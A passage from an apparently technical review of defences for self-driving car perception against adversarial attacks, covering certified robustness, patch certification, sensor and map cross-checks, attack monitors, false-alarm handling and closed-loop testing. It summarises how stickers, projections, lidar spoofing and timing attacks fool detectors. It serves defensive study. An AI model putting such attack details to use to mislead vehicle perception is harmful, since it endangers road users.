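The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little. The new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the share of copies in each class cannot change much. With two classes, a change of length s can reduce the leading class's share to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). The answer stays the same as long as this bound is above one half, which holds when s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

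With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. A sticker that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.5 in each of their three colour values produces a change of length √(3,000 × 0.5²), or about 27, which is more than 40 times the radius. Changing even one pixel by that much produces a change of length 0.87, which is outside the guarantee. To stay within the radius, a change spread evenly over all 1,000 pixels could alter each colour value by only about 0.012, or 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

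A higher p_A would not close the gap, because software has to estimate p_A from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the radius at σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.9, at 99.9% confidence. Stronger noise increases the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. A radius of 27 with the original probabilities would require a σ of about 21, or 21 times the whole range from black to white.

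Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in many classes. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed model classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and they could certify 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, those figures were 44% and, at a radius of 3, 12%. The method is an advance on proofs that only worked for small networks, but it covers faint changes across a picture, not visible stickers.

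### Guarantees against patches

Guarantees against patches use a more suitable Δ, under which the attacker can change pixels in any way but only within one region of limited size. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides such a guarantee for detectors, and Wu and colleagues were still using it as a comparison in 2026.

ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it makes two copies of the picture, each with a different side blanked out, and it runs an ordinary detector on all 120 copies. If an adversarial patch lies entirely on one side of a line, the copy with that side blanked out contains none of it. ObjectSeeker combines the detections from all the copies with those from the full picture, so an object that the detector finds in a patch-free copy stays in the result.

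To certify an object in a test image, Xiang and colleagues checked every allowed position of the patch. The object passed only if, for each position, the detector still found it clearly enough in at least one patch-free copy of the image. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

The table gives the share of objects that passed, assuming one square patch covering 1% of the picture. VOC and COCO are standard collections of everyday photographs. Each range covers the results for two detectors.

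| Position of the patch | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 59–68% | 35–42% |
| Close to the object | 47–55% | 25–29% |
| On the object | 18–23% | 12–16% |

Stickers on a stop sign belong in the last row. In the proof, an object also counts as detected if the software finds any part of it, however small. Finding a small part may not be enough to locate a stop sign accurately.

A patch covering 1% of the picture is too large to be a useful test for a distant sign. If a camera with a 60-degree field of view records pictures 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 20 metres away is about 42 pixels across and fills less than 0.2% of the picture. The 1% patch is 96 pixels across and could cover the sign completely, so nobody could prove that a detector would find the sign. A maker would have to certify much smaller patches, sized relative to the sign,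 at the distances where the car must decide to brake.

The number of patches matters as well. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches, each half the original size, on 200 VOC images. With the patches on the object, the share that passed was 5.1%. To be sure of removing both patches, the software had to try every pair of masks from a set of 40, which made 1,600 combinations. Three patches would need 64,000. The 2018 attack on the YOLO detector used two stickers. A proof could treat them as one larger patch, but that patch would also hide much of the sign.

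ObjectSeeker performed little better in tests than its low guarantees suggest. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the redesigned stop-sign patch succeeded in 65% of images against ObjectSeeker, compared with 73% against the unprotected detector. ObjectSeeker also took nearly 97 times as long to run as the unprotected detector. Xiang and colleagues had reached 25 frames a second with it, but they used eight graphics processors and other speed-ups.

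Much of the newer work concerns classifiers rather than detectors. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed to cover every possible patch position, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) applies formal verification to patch attacks by replacing the exact problem with an easier one.

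*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the correct label, from certified detection, which guarantees only an alert. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend certified detection to images that the model already misclassifies without a patch. An alert is easier to guarantee than a correct label, but the car then needs a safe way to respond, and frequent alerts would make the car stop or slow down often.

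### What a guarantee adds to a safety case

In their notes on the golf-cart project, Bloomfield and colleagues reject pointwise robustness as evidence for a vehicle's safety. They "fail to see the claim for which pointwise robustness can provide support". They object to its distance measure and its dependence on chosen images, and say it is hard to prove for large networks.

Distance between images is a poor guide to what people notice. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, brightening every value by 0.07 moves the image by about 27, the same distance as the 1,000-pixel sticker described above. A driver would hardly care about the brightening but could easily see the sticker, so no choice of η includes all harmless changes and excludes all serious ones.

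A proof also applies only to images close to the one chosen for it, and a maker cannot list every image its cars will record. The verification methods that Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed were slow. One early case study used a network with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons, and a later one used hundreds, still far fewer than a modern detector has.

A more basic objection is that there is no complete specification to verify a detector against, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are stop signs. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that formal verification can work where engineers can state exactly what the software should do. They cite a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which a conventional lookup table already gave the right answers, and they expect that some planning software could also qualify.

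The best reply is to treat each labelled image as a small piece of the missing specification and join the pieces statistically. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines robustness checks with an operational profile, which describes how often the system meets each kind of input. The calculation resembles the earlier sum over conditions such as low sun, but uses small groups of similar images. The profile gives each group's share of inputs, and robustness checks help estimate how often the model fails within that group. The result is a probability of failure that a safety case can use. The paper also includes templates for the safety argument and case studies on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles.

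Randomly sampling test images from the streets where the cars will drive largely addresses the concern that the images were hand-picked. If the maker can prove for 900 of 1,000 such images of stop signs that no patch within the assumed limits would make the model misread the sign, it can infer that the same proof would succeed for about 90% of similar images.

The attacker can still choose the sign, and will prefer one of the 10% that did not pass. A robotaxi company can reduce this problem by recording every permanent stop sign in its area, in varied light, and certifying each one separately. It would then know at which signs its cars depended most on the map, and could inspect those signs more often. A maker of Level 5 cars could not do this, because those cars have no fixed area.

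The complaint about distance is still justified for smoothing. Patch guarantees partly address it, since the area of a sticker is physically meaningful, but the manufacturer must still justify the size and number of stickers it assumes. Projected light and infrared can change the whole sign, in which case a small-patch guarantee does not cover them.

Network size is less of a barrier than it was in 2020 because smoothing and masking work with any network, though they require running the model many times for each picture. The larger problem for detectors is that few objects pass the robustness check when the patch is on the object.

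A rough calculation suggests that the current figures fall far short of supporting a claim about the car. In the earlier example at 35 mph, the car had 0.6 seconds, or 12 frames, before it had to brake, and its tracker needed four detections in a row. If each frame independently had an 18% chance of passing the proof, the chance that at least four consecutive frames would pass would be below 1%. At 90% per frame, it would be about 98%. Frames of the same sign are not independent, so a maker would need to certify recorded approaches and count how often four consecutive frames pass.

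Proofs about recorded images also do not show whether a frame is trustworthy when the car records it. If a sticker is already on the sign, x is the altered image, and a large certified radius may show only that the wrong answer is stable. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify images that already contain a patch when the system is in use.

Bloomfield and colleagues were right that pointwise robustness cannot show that a vehicle is safe, but too strict in denying it any role. A patch guarantee can support a narrow claim, such as that no single sticker up to a stated size can hide a particular sign during a recorded approach. The company has no such recording for a temporary sign, so it can cite only the share of similar signs that passed.

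## Cross-checks, monitors and safe stopping

Neither testing nor proof can show that a perception model will resist every altered sign. A maker can instead assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and design the rest of the car to limit the harm. A second sensor and a stored map give the car other information about the sign, and a check over time compares each reading with earlier ones. A run-time monitor checks for evidence of trouble, and the car follows a predefined safe response if the monitor finds any. Each of these layers is useful only if it still works when the camera's model has failed.

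### What lidar and maps add at a stop sign

Lidar can measure a sign's position, size and rough shape. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, about seven fall across a 75-centimetre sign 30 metres away. Seven beams are enough to detect a plate, and perhaps to detect that its corners are missing, but far too few to read a word.

Checking a sign's shape is still useful, because in many countries only stop signs are octagonal. If the camera's model reads a speed limit on an octagonal plate, the reading is suspect. The check cannot distinguish a real stop sign from a copy, or detect an attack that changes one speed limit into another.

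A stored map is more useful, because stickers on a sign do not change it. Waymo (2020) describes maps that include stop signs, speed limits and lane lines. Its cars compare live sensor data with the map. A car that detects a change in the road can reroute itself and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet.

Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, patented one way to compare a sign with the map in *Stop sign detection and response* (Silver, Ferguson and colleagues, 2016). When a car identifies a stop sign, it checks whether the map has one at the same position and whether the detected sign's apparent size and angle are right. If the map lists none, the car decides whether the sign applies to it from details such as the sign's height, its position relative to the lanes, and whether it is next to a person or a school bus.

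The patent does not show what Waymo's cars do today. Its method starts when the car detects a stop sign, so it does not cover a mapped sign that the camera misses. To handle that case, the car has to stop at the mapped line even if it detects no sign there.

Temporary and hand-held signs are not on any map, so a car cannot use its map to check whether to obey them. Futurism describes a Waymo car that stopped abruptly and would not turn left while a construction worker pointed a stop sign at it. In Arizona, Jason Carr stopped several Waymo cars by standing near the road in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, according to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*. A car that ignored every unmapped stop sign would not stop for the T-shirt, but it would also ignore the stop signs on school buses and those held by road workers.

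Some cars build their map from camera images as they drive, so the map is not an independent check on the camera. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) used an image generator to find realistic changes to recorded street scenes that make such a map wrong. The changes removed 57.7% of the road boundaries that the software would otherwise detect. A stored map avoids this weakness but needs its own protection. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) recommends that cars check who sent each map update and whether anyone has altered it.

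### When two checks fail together

Two channels, such as a camera and a map, that each fail at one stop sign in 1,000 both fail at only one in a million if, as in the earlier example, their failures are independent. In general, if each channel fails with a small probability p and ρ is the correlation between their failures:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

For failures this rare, ρ is roughly the share of one channel's failures that also occur in the other because of a shared cause. If that share is 5%, the two channels fail together about 50 times in a million, 50 times as often as independent channels would.

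| Share of failures with a common cause | Signs per million at which both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 57% | 571 |

The 57% is the lowest correlation between two networks' errors in the main experiment of *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). The three researchers trained pairs of neural networks to classify handwritten letters or small photographs. Even when the two networks had different designs and learned from separate images, the correlation was 57% to 66%. Using separate training images lowered it somewhat, but using different designs made almost no difference.

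These networks were small and made errors far more often than once in 1,000 images, so the figures may not apply to a car. If they did, adding a second network would reduce the number of missed signs by less than half.

The networks' errors coincided most when the networks were most confident. The correlation was 0.99 or higher for the eighth of the images with the most confident answers, and between 0.23 and 0.45 for the least confident eighth. Mislabelled test images may explain part of the difference. But if driving networks behave similarly, a second network is least useful against confident errors, which are also the ones that don't prompt a car to request help.

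A maker has a strong incentive to assume that two channels fail independently, because this reduces the testing it has to do. To show with 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than one sign in a million, the maker needs about three million test encounters without a miss. If it can multiply the two channels' failure rates, it needs only about 3,700 encounters for each. But the maker also has to show that the channels are independent, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

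Separately written programs in conventional software also tend to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and colleagues report that adding a second, separately written program typically makes joint failure 10 to 100 times rarer than failure of one program alone. That is a large gain, but independence would make joint failure 1,000 times rarer in the example above. One explanation is that developers who work separately still make similar mistakes on the hardest cases.

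Retraining can also create new shared failures. In one of the golf-cart team's experiments, more training raised a network's accuracy at classifying internet traffic from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network got 784 test items wrong, out of about 170,000, that it had got right before. If a car's camera model stopped recognising objects that the lidar also misses, the two channels would fail together on those objects, even if the camera's average accuracy improved.

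All these figures describe ordinary errors, but an attacker can deliberately create a shared cause of error. The false lidar points described earlier did this by agreeing with the camera's detection of a real car. Software also needs accurate timing to match each camera frame with the lidar scan from the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks that disrupt this matching, and recommends securing the timestamps and using several time sources.

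An attacker can also choose a sign that is too new to be on the map, as in the earlier junction example. If stickers on that sign fool the camera half the time, the camera and the map both fail on half of all approaches to it, even though across the city they fail together only about once in a million ordinary encounters.

### Checking readings against time and motion

A stop sign does not turn into a speed limit sign as a car approaches it, so a sudden change in the sign's label suggests an error or an attack. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives a language model seven frames of perception data to check for such changes. In one case, the car identified a stop sign in the first three frames and began to slow down. The attacker changed the label to a speed limit from the fourth frame on, and the language model detected the inconsistency.

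The check worked because the first three readings were correct. But a sticker is usually on the sign before the car arrives, and it can cause the model to misread the sign from the first detection onwards. The readings are then wrong but consistent, so the check misses the error. Remembering signs, as some production cars do, has the same limit, because the car must read the sign correctly at least once.

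Other checks compare an object's class with how it moves. Man, Muller and colleagues built one called PercepGuard, described in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. It predicts an object's class from the boxes the tracker has drawn around it over time, ignoring the image inside them. If this prediction differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, an object labelled as a person is probably a car if its box is wide and it keeps pace with a fast-moving car.

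On recorded driving data, PercepGuard caught up to 99% of attacks and raised false alarms in at most 5% of normal cases. Attackers who knew about the check could also change the shape of the boxes, which lowered the detection rate to 85.6%. When Man and colleagues added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, the rate returned to 99% in simulation. In physical tests with patterns shown on a screen or projected, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

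*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes an earlier lidar check, which compared the positions of detected vehicles with those predicted from their previous motion. It caught 98% of spoofed cars. Muller, Man and colleagues report in *VOGUES* (2024) that evading their newer check requires changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

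These are good results for vehicles and pedestrians, but motion reveals little about a traffic sign. Stop signs and speed limit signs both stand still at the roadside, so their boxes grow the same way as the car approaches. Checking fixed features such as shape, colour and text is more promising for signs. Man and colleagues cite one such check, which uses the fact that a stop sign must be octagonal.

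### Monitors and attack detectors

A run-time monitor is a separate, usually simpler, component that checks the system while it drives and can trigger a safe response. The golf cart's monitor used lidar to look for objects in the camera's blind spot and overrode the other controls if anything came too close. It did not need to classify the object, so a pattern designed to fool an image classifier would not affect it. But even a simple monitor needs testing. In Bloomfield and colleagues' tests, the lidar log showed that the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did. This kind of monitor also cannot detect that a stop sign is missing from the car's list of objects.

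Other monitors are machine-learned models that look for the attack itself. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) first measured how much damage attacks on cameras could do. They tested two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1.1-kilometre route in the CARLA simulator. One attack blurred the images with sound, another added coloured stripes with electromagnetic interference, and the third digitally added ghost objects. The other sensors worked normally.

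The driving score was the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring only every eleventh frame still cut it to 36. However, the scores for individual settings were erratic. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack but 100 under some levels of interference.

The AD² detector compares overlapping views from three cameras in two consecutive frames. Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 samples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another, of which 1,780 were normal. It classified every sample correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each.

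The perfect score applies to the three kinds of attack that the detector had learned to recognise, none of which involved an altered sign. Stickers would be hard for this method to detect because they are part of a real object, so they look much the same to every camera that can see the sign and change little between frames. Sahu and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require impractically precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but this does not apply to attackers who change the images digitally.

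A team at Qualcomm, a chip company, did test its detector on a stop sign. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run two different models on each camera image. One draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines. If the models find N₁ and N₂ objects, and M of these match in both place and class, the consistency score works out as:

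C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

The detector raises an alarm when the score for agreement between two models is low. For one pair of models, the score was 0.91 on ordinary images but no more than 0.1 when an attack targeted only one of them. Chen and colleagues then designed an attack that aimed to fool both models into giving matching wrong answers, which raised the score to 0.52. The detector could still separate most attacked images from normal ones, with a result of 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

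In the road test, the team drove towards a printed, altered stop sign from 50 metres away. The box-drawing model missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the outlining model still found it, and the detector raised an alert. The software only logged the alert, so the test did not show how the car would respond to one. The attack targeted only one of the two models, and the team did not try a printed sign designed to fool both.

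The scoring method can miss an attack that hides a single sign in a busy street. Suppose the outlining model finds ten objects and the other model finds all of them except the stop sign. Then C is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the usual score for an ordinary image. A maker could avoid this by checking each important object separately, but the detector would then have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

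### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a fleet passes a million stop signs a day and its monitor raises a false alarm at 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day. If someone projects a pattern onto one sign to attack one car, and the monitor detects it, the real alarm is one of 1,001. Staff could review them all in a little over eight hours at half a minute each. But a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, and people who almost never find an attack may well overlook a real one.

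A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also lower than some published results. At PercepGuard's upper figure of 5%, the fleet would have 50,000 false alarms a day. AD² raised none in 1,780 normal samples, but at 95% confidence its true rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or 1,700 a day. The same rate produces many more alarms if it applies to each frame rather than each sign. If the monitor checked 40 frames on each approach, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each, it would raise a false alarm on about 4% of approaches.

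The company can find some attacks by looking at where the alarms occur. If the million encounters are spread evenly over 5,000 signs, cars pass each sign 200 times a day, and each sign averages 0.2 false alarms a day. If these occur at random, about six signs a day will have three or more, but only one sign every three or four days will have four or more. A company that waited for a sign's fourth alarm in a day would therefore have few false leads. An altered sign that fools half the cars would still reach four alarms in about an hour if the monitor caught most of the failures.

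In practice, false alarms are less evenly spread, because low sun or an overgrown hedge can cause one at the same sign every day. The method also fails against a projector aimed at a single car. A company can wait for a fourth alarm before it sends someone to look at the sign, but the car that raises the first alarm has to respond immediately.

### What the car should do after an alarm

Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, H₁ the harm from ignoring a real attack, and H₂ the harm from responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile if:

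q × H₁ > (1 − q) × H₂

If one alarm in 1,001 is real, and responding to a real attack prevents the harm, the car should respond only when ignoring an attack is more than 1,000 times as harmful as responding to a false alarm. Emergency braking in traffic may not meet that condition, but slowing down slightly probably does.

Slowing down also gives the car more time to resolve the disagreement. In the earlier example, a car at 35 mph that first recognised a stop sign 30 metres before the line had 0.6 seconds before it had to brake hard. At 25 mph, it would have about 1.75 seconds. However, a slower car is more exposed to patterns that work at close range. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* similarly recommends that a car slow down and leave more space when it has low confidence in its combined sensor data.

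How hard a driverless car brakes affects whether the driver behind can stop in time. Suppose that driver follows one second behind at 35 mph and takes a second and a half to react. If the driverless car brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, the driver will hit it even if they brake just as hard. If it brakes gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, the same driver can brake at 6 and stop with several metres to spare.

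If an alarm is raised at a mapped stop sign, the car can simply brake gently for the line, check for traffic and drive on. A false alarm then does no harm, because the car had to stop there anyway. The decision is harder when the map lists no sign, or when the alarm casts doubt on everything the cameras record.

If the car cannot resolve that doubt, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. The name can mislead, because some stopping places are far more dangerous than others. A proposal published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) would rank these places, which include an active traffic lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder and a parking lot. A car with unreliable cameras may be unable to reach the better places safely, so its maker needs to show which sensors it would use to get there.

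A stop near a railway in Texas shows how much a car's exact stopping position matters. On 7 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped between a crossing gate and the tracks, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. Waymo replied that the crossing lights had come on as the car approached, and that the car had made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres from the tracks. But MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss* reports that the company acknowledged the concern about stopping past the gate and paused its use of railway crossings.

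Excessive caution can cause problems even without an attack. Interfuser, one of the driving models in the AD² study, has a safety controller that limits its actions. Its scores generally fell less under attack than Transfuser's, but in the run without an attack it made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time about three-quarters of the way along the route. Similarly, a single mistaken brake command made the golf cart stop completely before it could accelerate again. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that it should brake only after several brake commands in a row. At 20 frames a second, waiting for four frames takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels about three metres.

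### Using the alarm to stop cars

The more strongly a car responds to an alarm, the more an attacker can achieve by triggering one. Making two channels disagree is easier than making them agree on the same wrong answer. A sticker that fools only one of two camera models may not make the car miss a stop sign, but it can still set off the alarm. If the car then brakes hard, the attacker has caused a dangerous stop with a much weaker attack than one that fools both models.

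Man and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a car stop on a highway by causing it to classify the vehicle ahead as a person. PercepGuard is meant to catch that error, but the car would still be in danger if it responded to the alarm by stopping in the lane. The people who used the T-shirt in Arizona and the traffic cones in San Francisco and Denver also relied on the cars' caution, and they used no machine learning.

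An alarm is more serious when it affects many cars at once. During the San Francisco power cut, dark traffic lights affected many cars together and caused the backlog of requests. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. A rule for responding to alarms that is safe for a small fleet can therefore cause gridlock in a large one.

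A maker can limit the abuse by having cars slow down instead of stopping, letting them drive on automatically once the way is clear, and routing other cars around a junction where several have raised alarms. These measures also have drawbacks. For example, if a car drives on after a few seconds, an attacker only has to hide a real sign for that long to make the car ignore it.

Whether a car should stop in response to a doubtful reading depends on where it is. At a junction, it can treat a doubtful stop sign as real, because a gentle stop at the line delays the car by only a few seconds and human drivers expect cars to stop there. On a motorway, a stationary car is a serious hazard, so it is usually safer to slow down gradually, allow more space and keep moving until the car can leave the traffic lane.

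## Testing the whole vehicle against an attacker

A car that slows down after an alarm records different images from one that keeps its speed, so a maker can test this response only by letting the car act on its own perception. Engineers call this closed-loop testing. In an open-loop test, the software processes a fixed recording, so its decisions do not affect the next frame.

The difference between recorded and closed-loop tests matters most when errors build up. Suppose a pattern on the road makes the software steer one degree off course at 30 mph. In a recording, a human driver kept the car in the middle of the lane, so the test shows the same small error in every frame. In a closed loop, the car drifts 23 centimetres sideways every second and is more than a metre off course after five seconds. The camera's view may then differ from anything in the software's training, and the error may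 grow, or the software may steer back. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, cites evidence that the two kinds of test can disagree about which inputs cause failures.

Closed-loop results also depend on how the simulator handles time and scoring. In the camera attacks that Sahu and colleagues simulated, the simulator paused at each step until the driving software responded. Real traffic keeps moving while the software computes, so this set-up cannot reveal an attack that works by slowing the software down. Their driving score fell by half when the car hit a pedestrian but by only a fifth when it ran a stop sign. A car that ran one stop sign and finished its route would still score 80 out of 100, so a manufacturer making a claim about stop signs should count missed stops separately.

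### From the simulator to the street

| Setting | What it can show about an attack | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the whole driving software responds over thousands of approaches, including those that end in a crash | Whether a real camera would record the pattern in the same way |
| Small-scale vehicle | Whether the attack survives real light, a real lens and real computing delays | How a full-size car would respond at road speed |
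| Test track | Whether a full-size car with its own sensors stops at an altered sign | How often it would fail across many streets and kinds of weather |
| Public road | How the car copes with ordinary signs and whatever tampering it happens to meet | How it copes with a planned attack, which nobody can safely stage in traffic |

Engineers also combine these settings. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the car's own computer receives simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on an empty track and responds to virtual traffic, which tests its real brakes without endangering other road users. If the altered sign is also virtual, however, the test does not show how a real camera would capture it. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that readers cannot tell from these labels which parts of a test are real.

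*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for testing vehicles against 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. It connects to two laboratory vehicles and five production models, including the Tesla Model 3. The description gives no attack results. One of the platform's measures is how often a human driver takes over, which suits a supervised car but would have to change for a Level 4 car.

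Researchers usually use simulation to test attacks that involve people. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested T-shirts designed to make a detector classify pedestrians as stop signs, and used the CARLA simulator because a physical test would be costly and could endanger the people wearing the shirts.

### Checking the simulator

A simulator that is easier than real driving gives the maker false confidence, while one that is harder leads engineers to work on failures that would never happen on a road. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies used measures from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulated street can therefore look convincing even though no one has checked that the car stops in the same cases as it would on a real one.

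Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, made this check for printed patches, but only for the perception model. They rebuilt real scenes in 3D from photographs, attached the patch to an object, and generated views from new distances and angles to map the viewing conditions under which the attack works. In seven scenes where they also photographed a real patch, the simulated success rates agreed with the physical ones by 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for the usual method of pasting a distorted patch onto a flat picture.

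Despite the reassuring second figure, the simulation was seriously wrong at close range and steep angles, where the pasted patch often succeeded and the real one almost never did. A car records a roadside sign from these angles in the last few metres. A maker should therefore compare the simulator with reality at each distance that matters for braking, because a large error at one distance may not show in an overall average.

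Yuan and Zhang also found that patches designed to work from one chosen viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range around it. Their scenes are mostly static and include no driving software, so the method does not replace a closed-loop test, though it could supply realistic images for one.

### Altered signs in fog and glare

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the American standards institute NIST examined the combined effect of an altered sign and bad weather. They moved a simulated car towards a stop sign at a constant 30 mph in CARLA and ran five detectors on its camera images.

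The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles with four degrees of obstruction (3⁵ × 4). Another 1,056 used harsher weather and added trees, bushes, graffiti and adversarial patches. At each distance, the team calculated the average confidence of the five detectors and how much they disagreed. The detectors passed if their average reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and stayed there. The team calculated that distance as:

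stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. At 30 mph, with one second to react, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. The team used the dry figure throughout, so a test in heavy rain may have counted as a pass even though a real car could not have stopped in time.

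The table gives some of the worst cases.

| Sign and conditions | Average confidence at the stopping distance | Closer to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 | Rose and fell, and stayed high only from about 8 metres |
| Altered sign, sun glare | 0.40 | Reached 0.82 at 20 metres, then fell back to 0.40 at 17 |
| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | Reached 0.75 only at 11 to 12 metres |
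| Ordinary sign partly hidden by a parked ambulance, clear weather | About 0 | Reached 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres |

Glare made no difference to the altered sign at the stopping distance, but fog and low sun made a large difference. The case studies did not test a clean sign in the same fog, so we can't tell how much of the drop in fog came from the alteration. The parked ambulance, which required no computation, did about as much harm as the worst attack.

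These figures describe the detectors, not a car's behaviour. The simulated car never braked, so the test was open-loop. The figures are also averages across five detectors, and no car drives on such an average. An average of 0.40 could mean that two detectors are certain and three have found nothing, and a car using either of the first two would stop. On the other hand, the altered signs came from earlier research, so an attacker who designed a pattern for a particular detector might do more damage. CARLA also simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur.

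The team made a few runs with a real car, a human driver and an ordinary stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, the average was still about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres, and the five detectors agreed so closely that a monitor checking for disagreement between models would not have raised an alarm.

### Small cars with real cameras

Small robot cars allow closed-loop tests with a real camera and real motors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used cars that a neural network steered along a track at 1 to 2 metres a second. It tested each attack in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

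Projecting false lane lines onto the floor shifted the steering by an average of 0.27 on the controller's scale, with almost no effect on processing time. Overwriting the steering commands shifted the steering by 0.72. A gradient attack on the camera images shifted it by 0.42, raised processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%.

Only the projector result applies directly to attacks from the roadside, because the other attackers had already broken into the car's software. The gradient attack slowed the car's computer because the car's own processor had to compute it. A sticker designed in advance would not slow the computer, so a monitor that checks for unusual computing load would not detect it, just as it would not have detected the projector.

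The small car's low speed limits how far these results apply to a full-size car. At 2 metres a second and 30 frames a second, it records an image every 7 centimetres, whereas the car in the earlier stop-sign example moved 67 centimetres between frames. The small car therefore has roughly ten times as many frames per metre in which to make an error or recover from one. Above 3 metres a second, its normal steering became so unstable that the effects of attacks were hard to distinguish.

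### Searching for errors the planner cannot tolerate

All these tests start with a particular attack or obstruction. Engineers can also start with the planner and search for perception errors that it cannot tolerate, whatever might cause them. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues did this at Five AI, a British developer of driving software, in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023).

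Let y be the true positions of the vehicles during a drive, and ŷ the faulty version that the planner receives. A standard accuracy score, m(ŷ, y), is 1 when perception is perfect. A second measure, r(τ), becomes negative if the resulting drive τ breaks a rule, for instance by ending in a collision. The search tries to:

maximise m(ŷ, y) such that r(τ) < 0

The program looks for the most accurate perception that still makes the car crash. It first hides one nearby vehicle for the whole drive. If the car hits that vehicle, the program shortens the hidden period by repeated halving until the collision only just happens. It then restores missed detections at random, with small errors in position and direction, and keeps each change that raises the score without preventing the collision.

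The search found collisions for both planners in all five traffic scenarios. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the detections sent to the planner scored 0.98, with 389 correct detections, one miss and an average position error of 6 centimetres. Most of the damaging errors scored better than 99% of the real detector's results on recorded drives.

High scores and collisions can occur together because the score averages over every vehicle and every frame, while a collision may result from a brief error about one vehicle. The errors clustered when another vehicle was close. Some of them gradually shifted that vehicle's apparent position, causing tracking errors much as the *ControlLoc* patch does.

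Before the search, the team had adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical perception errors per scenario caused no collision. The search then found failures that the random sampling had not revealed.

It is unclear how likely those failures are on a road. Small random changes to the errors often prevented the collision, so each failure occupies only a small region among all possible errors. But the individual errors were fairly likely under a statistical model of the detector. Finding the total probability would require adding up the probabilities of every damaging error, which Sadeghi and colleagues explain is impossible in practice. They could not establish whether the total was above or below an acceptable limit.

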